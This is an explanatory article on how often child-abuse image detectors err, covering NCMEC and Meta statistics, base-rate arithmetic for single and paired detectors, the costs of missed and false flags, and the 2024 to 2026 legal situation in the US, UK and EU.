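When a detector misses an abusive image, the child in it suffers most of the harm. A false flag harms the user who uploaded the picture, burdens the people who must check it, and can delay help for a child whose case is in the same queue. Companies and child-protection organisations publish many figures about detection, but few are direct counts of errors. The same number of errors can also give a tiny or an alarming error rate, depending on the total it is divided by.

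### What the official figures count

NCMEC received 21.3 million reports of suspected child sexual exploitation in 2025, all but about 170,000 of them from companies. The companies' reports contained 61.8 million files, including 29.4 million images and 26.3 million videos. Just over 300 companies sent reports, and five of them sent more than three quarters of the total, so a change at one large platform can shift the worldwide figure.

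Just under half of the reported images and 28% of the videos were unique and the rest were repeats, so the number of reports does not equal the number of crimes or children. NCMEC identified more than 53,000 reports, about one in 400, as urgent or as involving a child in imminent danger.

NCMEC also sorts reports by how useful they are to the police. A "referral" contains enough information to act on, usually details of the user, the imagery and a possible location. An "informational" report lacks such details or concerns a viral image that many people have already reported. NCMEC counted more than 18.8 million referrals and more than 4.5 million informational reports in 2025. These figures add up to more than the total number of reports, so neither can be expressed as a share of that total.

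Neither category measures a detector's accuracy. More than 10% of the industry's reports lacked the information NCMEC needed to work out where the offence took place. Amazon's AI division sent over 1.1 million reports of suspected CSAM in AI training data, without any information about an offender or victim that police could act on. Those files may well have shown real abuse. But a false match on an account with a full name and address could look like a useful referral.

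Few countries publish how their police assessed the reports they received. Germany's Federal Criminal Police Office received about 206,000 reports from NCMEC in 2024 and judged slightly more than half of them relevant under German criminal law. The other reports give a rough upper limit on false positives, but the true number must be lower because some files are illegal in one country and legal in another.

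### Reversals after an appeal

Meta's *EU CSAM derogation report 2025* covers private messages on Messenger and Instagram that involved a user in the EU. It reports that in 2024 Meta acted on about 1.5 million images and videos, users appealed about 76,900 of those decisions, and Meta reversed about 1,800. Meta gives the reversals as 0.12% of all the items it acted on, but they were 2.3% of the appealed decisions.

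The true share of wrong decisions could be higher than either figure. Only about 5% of the decisions led to an appeal. If the rest were wrong as often as the appealed ones, Meta would have made about 35,000 mistakes instead of 1,800. That estimate is probably too high, since people who have done nothing wrong have more reason to appeal. However, some innocent users may not have appealed, and the count of 1,800 also leaves out any appeals that Meta wrongly rejected.

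Both percentages leave out the harmless images that Meta never flagged, so neither is a detector's false-positive rate. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* shows how much the choice of denominator matters. Across all kinds of rule-breaking content, Meta estimated that about one removal in ten was a mistake, but that these mistakes made up less than one in 1,000 of all the items people posted. The estimates are weak evidence about CSAM detection in particular, because most of Meta's rules concern other things.

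### Why rare abuse produces many false flags

Even an accurate detector can produce mostly false flags. Suppose a platform scans 1 billion images, of which 10,000 are abusive. Its detector finds 90% of the abusive images and wrongly flags 0.01% of the harmless ones. It catches 9,000 abusive images and misses 1,000, but it also flags about 100,000 harmless images, so only about one flag in 12 is correct.

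In general, if π is the share of images that are abusive, s the share of those that the detector finds, and f its false-positive rate, the share of flags that are correct is

πs / (πs + (1 − π)f).

When π is very small, finding more of the abusive images hardly changes the share of flagged images that are abusive. Finding all 10,000 would raise that share only from 8% to 9%. Reducing the false-positive rate to 0.001% would raise it from 8% to 47%.

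Of the items Microsoft processed in 2024, it identified a smaller share as CSAM than the example assumes, so the example does not exaggerate how rare abusive images are.

Suppose the platform adds a second detector and acts only when both flag an image. On its own, the second detector finds 90% of abusive images and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. Its effect depends on whether it makes mistakes on the same images as the first.

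| | Abusive images flagged | Harmless images flagged | Correct flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| First detector only | 9,000 | 100,000 | 8% |
| Second detector added, errors independent | 8,100 | 1,000 | 89% |
| Second detector added, errors correlated | 8,820 | 50,000 | 15% |

If the errors are independent, the second detector removes 99% of the false flags but misses another 900 abusive images. In the last row, it wrongly flags half of the harmless images that the first detector wrongly flagged, and it recognises 98% of the abusive images that the first one found. The platform then misses only 180 more abusive images, but it keeps half of its false flags.

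Testing each detector separately would not reveal the difference, since the second one has the same overall error rates in both cases. Even the correlation coefficient looks harmless. If f₁ and f₂ are the two false-positive rates and ρ is the correlation between the detectors' errors on harmless images, the chance that both wrongly flag an image is

f₁f₂ + ρ√(f₁(1 − f₁)f₂(1 − f₂)).

A correlation (ρ) of about 0.05 between the two detectors' errors is enough to produce the 50,000 false flags in the table. Because their error rates are so unequal, ρ could not exceed about 0.1 even if the second detector wrongly flagged every harmless image that the first did. To measure ρ, a platform would have to run both detectors on the same large set of harmless images and count how often both flagged the same image.

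A person can also do the second check. A reviewer's errors are nearly independent of the detector's when the picture is plainly harmless, but not when it is hard to judge, like the medical photographs that Google's staff misjudged.

In this example, 1,000 forged matches would increase the first detector's false flags by only 1%. If they all also triggered an independent second detector, they would double the number of false flags left after both checks.

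### What a missed image costs

Over the past 20 years, images of one child's abuse have appeared more than 1.4 million times in the files companies sent to NCMEC, an average of about 190 times a day. This count includes only copies that somebody found and reported. Each copy that a detector misses can spread further, and may still be spreading when the child is an adult.

Survivors describe the continued circulation of their images as a separate harm from the original abuse. In a survey of 150 survivors that the Canadian Centre for Child Protection published in 2017, nearly 70% said they worried about being recognised by someone who had seen the images, and 30 people said they had been. The respondents volunteered for the survey, so its percentages may not apply to all survivors.

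Some victims also ask for help removing the images. NCMEC received more than 5,700 reports directly from victims in 2025, over twice as many as the year before. Its Take It Down service, which computes hashes of sexual images taken before a person turned 18 and shares them with platforms, received more than 130,000 requests about 273,000 images and videos. The service can help only if the participating platforms' software recognises the copies. Companies take 2.6 days on average to remove an image or video after NCMEC notifies them, but NCMEC cannot send a notice about a copy that nobody has found.

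Missing a new image can be worse than missing an old one, because the new image may be the only sign that a child is being abused now. It can also cause hash matchers to miss every later copy, because the image's hash is added to a database only if a classifier detects the image or someone reports it. ECLAG's *Briefing note on the proposed CSAR* (2025), from a coalition of child-rights organisations, points out that databases of known CSAM exist only because people can detect unknown material and add it.

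The closest thing to an experiment on missed detections came in December 2020, when new EU rules on confidential communications removed the legal basis for scanning messages. Reports to NCMEC concerning EU countries fell by about 58% until a temporary law restored that legal basis the following year. The drop shows how much reporting depends on scanning, but not how many children went without help, because many reports concern the same images.

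In late March 2026, about a week before the permission lapsed again, Europol's director, Catherine de Bolle, expressed grave concerns about the effect on criminal investigations, according to Agence Europe's *Europol fears a sharp slowdown in investigations into online child sexual abuse*. The effect may have been smaller this time, because Google, Meta, Microsoft and Snapchat announced on 4 April, the day after the permission expired, that they would keep scanning voluntarily, according to Agence Europe's *Despite expiry of ePrivacy derogation, four internet giants will continue*.

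Better scanning of private messages would not affect other sources of abuse images. The IWF took action against 310,437 web addresses in 2025 and traced 63% of them to hosting services in EU countries, according to Digital Watch's *IWF data shows 63% of global child abuse content hosted*. Removing that material depends mainly on how quickly the hosting companies respond.

### What false flags cost the whole system

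In the invented example, reviewers who spent one minute on each of the 109,000 flags would need about 1,800 hours, or roughly a year of full-time work for one person. If an independent second detector filtered the flags first, they would need about 150 hours. The moderators who received eight months' work in 90 minutes after their company turned on PhotoDNA had no such filter. Real reviews can take much longer than a minute, especially when the reviewer has to read the messages around a picture.

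The reviewers in the example would also look at about 100,000 harmless pictures, many of them private. Scanning affects people's privacy even when the detector makes no mistakes. The EU now permits scanning under the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Regulation on a temporary derogation from certain provisions of Directive 2002/58/EC* (2026), which acknowledges that voluntary detection interferes with the privacy of every user of a service. The regulation adds that victims of abuse need confidential communication to speak to a trusted adult, a support organisation or a lawyer. Scanning therefore also reduces the privacy of some of the children it is meant to protect.

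False reports also take police time away from real ones. Of the 21.3 million reports in 2025, NCMEC found one in 400 to be urgent. If 1% had been false, a figure chosen only for illustration, there would have been about 213,000 false reports, or four for every urgent one. NCMEC's statistics do not record how many hours police spend on false reports. In countries where officers need a warrant to open an unviewed file, dismissing a false report can also take up a court's time.

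The harm from missed detections and false flags varies too much from case to case to be weighed by comparing how many of each occur. A false flag does little harm if a reviewer clears it within a minute, but it can do a great deal if it leads to a police search. A missed copy of an old image prolongs a survivor's distress, and a missed new image may leave a child with an abuser. A platform can often reduce the harm from false flags without missing more abuse, by opening files before reporting them and restoring accounts after successful appeals.

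### Duties in the United States and Britain

American law concentrates on what companies do after they find suspected CSAM. Section 2258A of the federal criminal code requires a company that becomes aware of such material on its service to report it to NCMEC. The REPORT Act of 2024 extended this duty to the online enticement of children and to child sex trafficking. In 2025, enticement reports grew by 158% and trafficking reports by 323%. NCMEC links both increases to the Act, so much of the growth may reflect the wider reporting duty rather than an increase in crime.

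The section doesn't require companies to search for CSAM, to have a person look at a file before reporting it, or to offer the user an appeal. Companies have a reason to report when in doubt, because reporting a doubtful picture meets their obligation, while wrongly clearing a picture may mean they have failed to report a crime.

Britain comes closer to requiring companies to search. Under the Online Safety Act 2023, Ofcom issues codes of practice, and companies that follow them are treated as complying with the relevant duties. Since March 2025, the codes have recommended perceptual hash matching for large services with a medium or high risk of CSAM images, and for file-sharing services and some smaller platforms with a high risk. They also recommend that people review an appropriate proportion of the matches, not necessarily all.

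This recommendation does not cover private messages, but the Act lets Ofcom order a company to use approved technology to find CSAM in them. The Act also contains a duty to report child sexual exploitation to the National Crime Agency, and requires services to let users complain if they lose content or an account.

### The European Union's temporary permission

EU rules on confidential communications have covered messaging and webmail services since December 2020, so companies need an exemption to scan messages for CSAM. A temporary exemption began in 2021 and ran until 3 April 2026. The European Commission proposed extending it to April 2028, while the Parliament preferred a narrower version that would end in August 2027. After negotiations failed, the Parliament rejected the Commission's proposal by 311 votes to 228, with 92 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Child sexual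 abuse online* (2026).

EU governments adopted a new exemption on 23 July, as Euronews' *EU temporarily extends controversial chat-scanning regime until 2028* (2026) reported. It allows but does not require companies to scan until 3 April 2028, and it excludes audio and all end-to-end encrypted messages.

The new law sets conditions that matter to a wrongly flagged user. A person must confirm any newly discovered abuse image, or any suspected grooming, before the company reports it. The company must let users complain, and if it removes their content or blocks their account, it must tell them how to seek redress from the company, a data-protection authority or a court. It must correct the consequences of errors without delay. It may keep data on a suspected case for at most 12 months.

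The confirmation rule covers only "material not previously identified" as CSAM. When an altered harmless picture matches a hash on the list, the company's software treats it as known material, so the rule doesn't apply and the company could report the picture without anyone looking at it. The law requires human oversight of the technology in general, and intervention "where necessary", but it lets the company decide when intervention is necessary.

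Companies must also publish the number and ratio of false positives for each technology, along with the complaints they received and the outcomes. The text does not specify the ratio's denominator. Meta reported its 0.12% under a requirement with the same wording in the previous law. The Commission must design a standard form for these reports, and it could make the figures far more useful by asking for the number of items scanned, flagged, reviewed, appealed and restored. Governments must also publish annual figures, including the number of children identified and offenders convicted.

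For posts outside private messages, the EU's Digital Services Act gives users of most online platforms a separate right to an explanation and a free internal appeal. The platform must not decide that appeal by automation alone. This would help the users who said Meta had rejected their appeals within minutes, if they live in the EU and Meta follows the rule.

### The stalled permanent law

The temporary exemption is meant to last until the EU agrees on a permanent law, which the Commission proposed in May 2022. The original draft would have extended scanning to end-to-end encrypted messages by checking them on the user's device, but the Parliament and the member states both rejected this (Rudl, 2026, *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen*). By late November 2026, negotiators had provisionally excluded encrypted messages, according to the anoni.net community's article *Encryption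 and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026).

The remaining dispute was about whom companies may scan and what they may look for. The Parliament wanted searches to target particular users, with a judge's approval, and to look only for known material. At least nine governments wanted companies to be allowed to scan everyone's unencrypted messages for known images, new images and grooming. Markéta Gregorová, who negotiates for the Greens in the Parliament, told Rudl that any law permitting mass surveillance would be illegal and would fail in court.

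The base-rate formula implies that targeting searches would make a detector's flags more reliable. Suppose a judge approved searches only of accounts in which one image in 100 was abusive, instead of one in 100,000. About 99% of the flags from the detector in the earlier example would then be correct, without any technical improvement. Restricting searches to known material would also avoid the errors that classifiers make on bath-time and medical photographs.

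Targeted searches miss material in the accounts of people whom nobody suspects. ECLAG objects that judges can already authorise searches of suspects, and that the scale of the problem requires wide scanning. Restricting detection to known images would also miss newly created CSAM. The Commission says that reports of such material have multiplied more than 200-fold in three years, partly because of AI, according to CADE's *EU extends interim rules for voluntary detection of online child sexual abuse* (2026). But the number of reports also depends on how hard companies look, so it does not measure the growth in abuse.

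In early December, the IWF urged the Irish government, which was chairing the talks, to reach an agreement "without delay", as O’Keeffe (2026) reported in *Child abuse campaigners call on Ireland to finalise EU law*. The negotiators had planned to finish on 8 December, but they failed to agree, according to Lekander (2026) in *EU’s Chat Control 2.0 talks over mass message scanning collapse*. Companies can keep scanning unencrypted messages under the temporary law, but they will lose that permission again in April 2028 unless the EU passes a permanent law or another extension.
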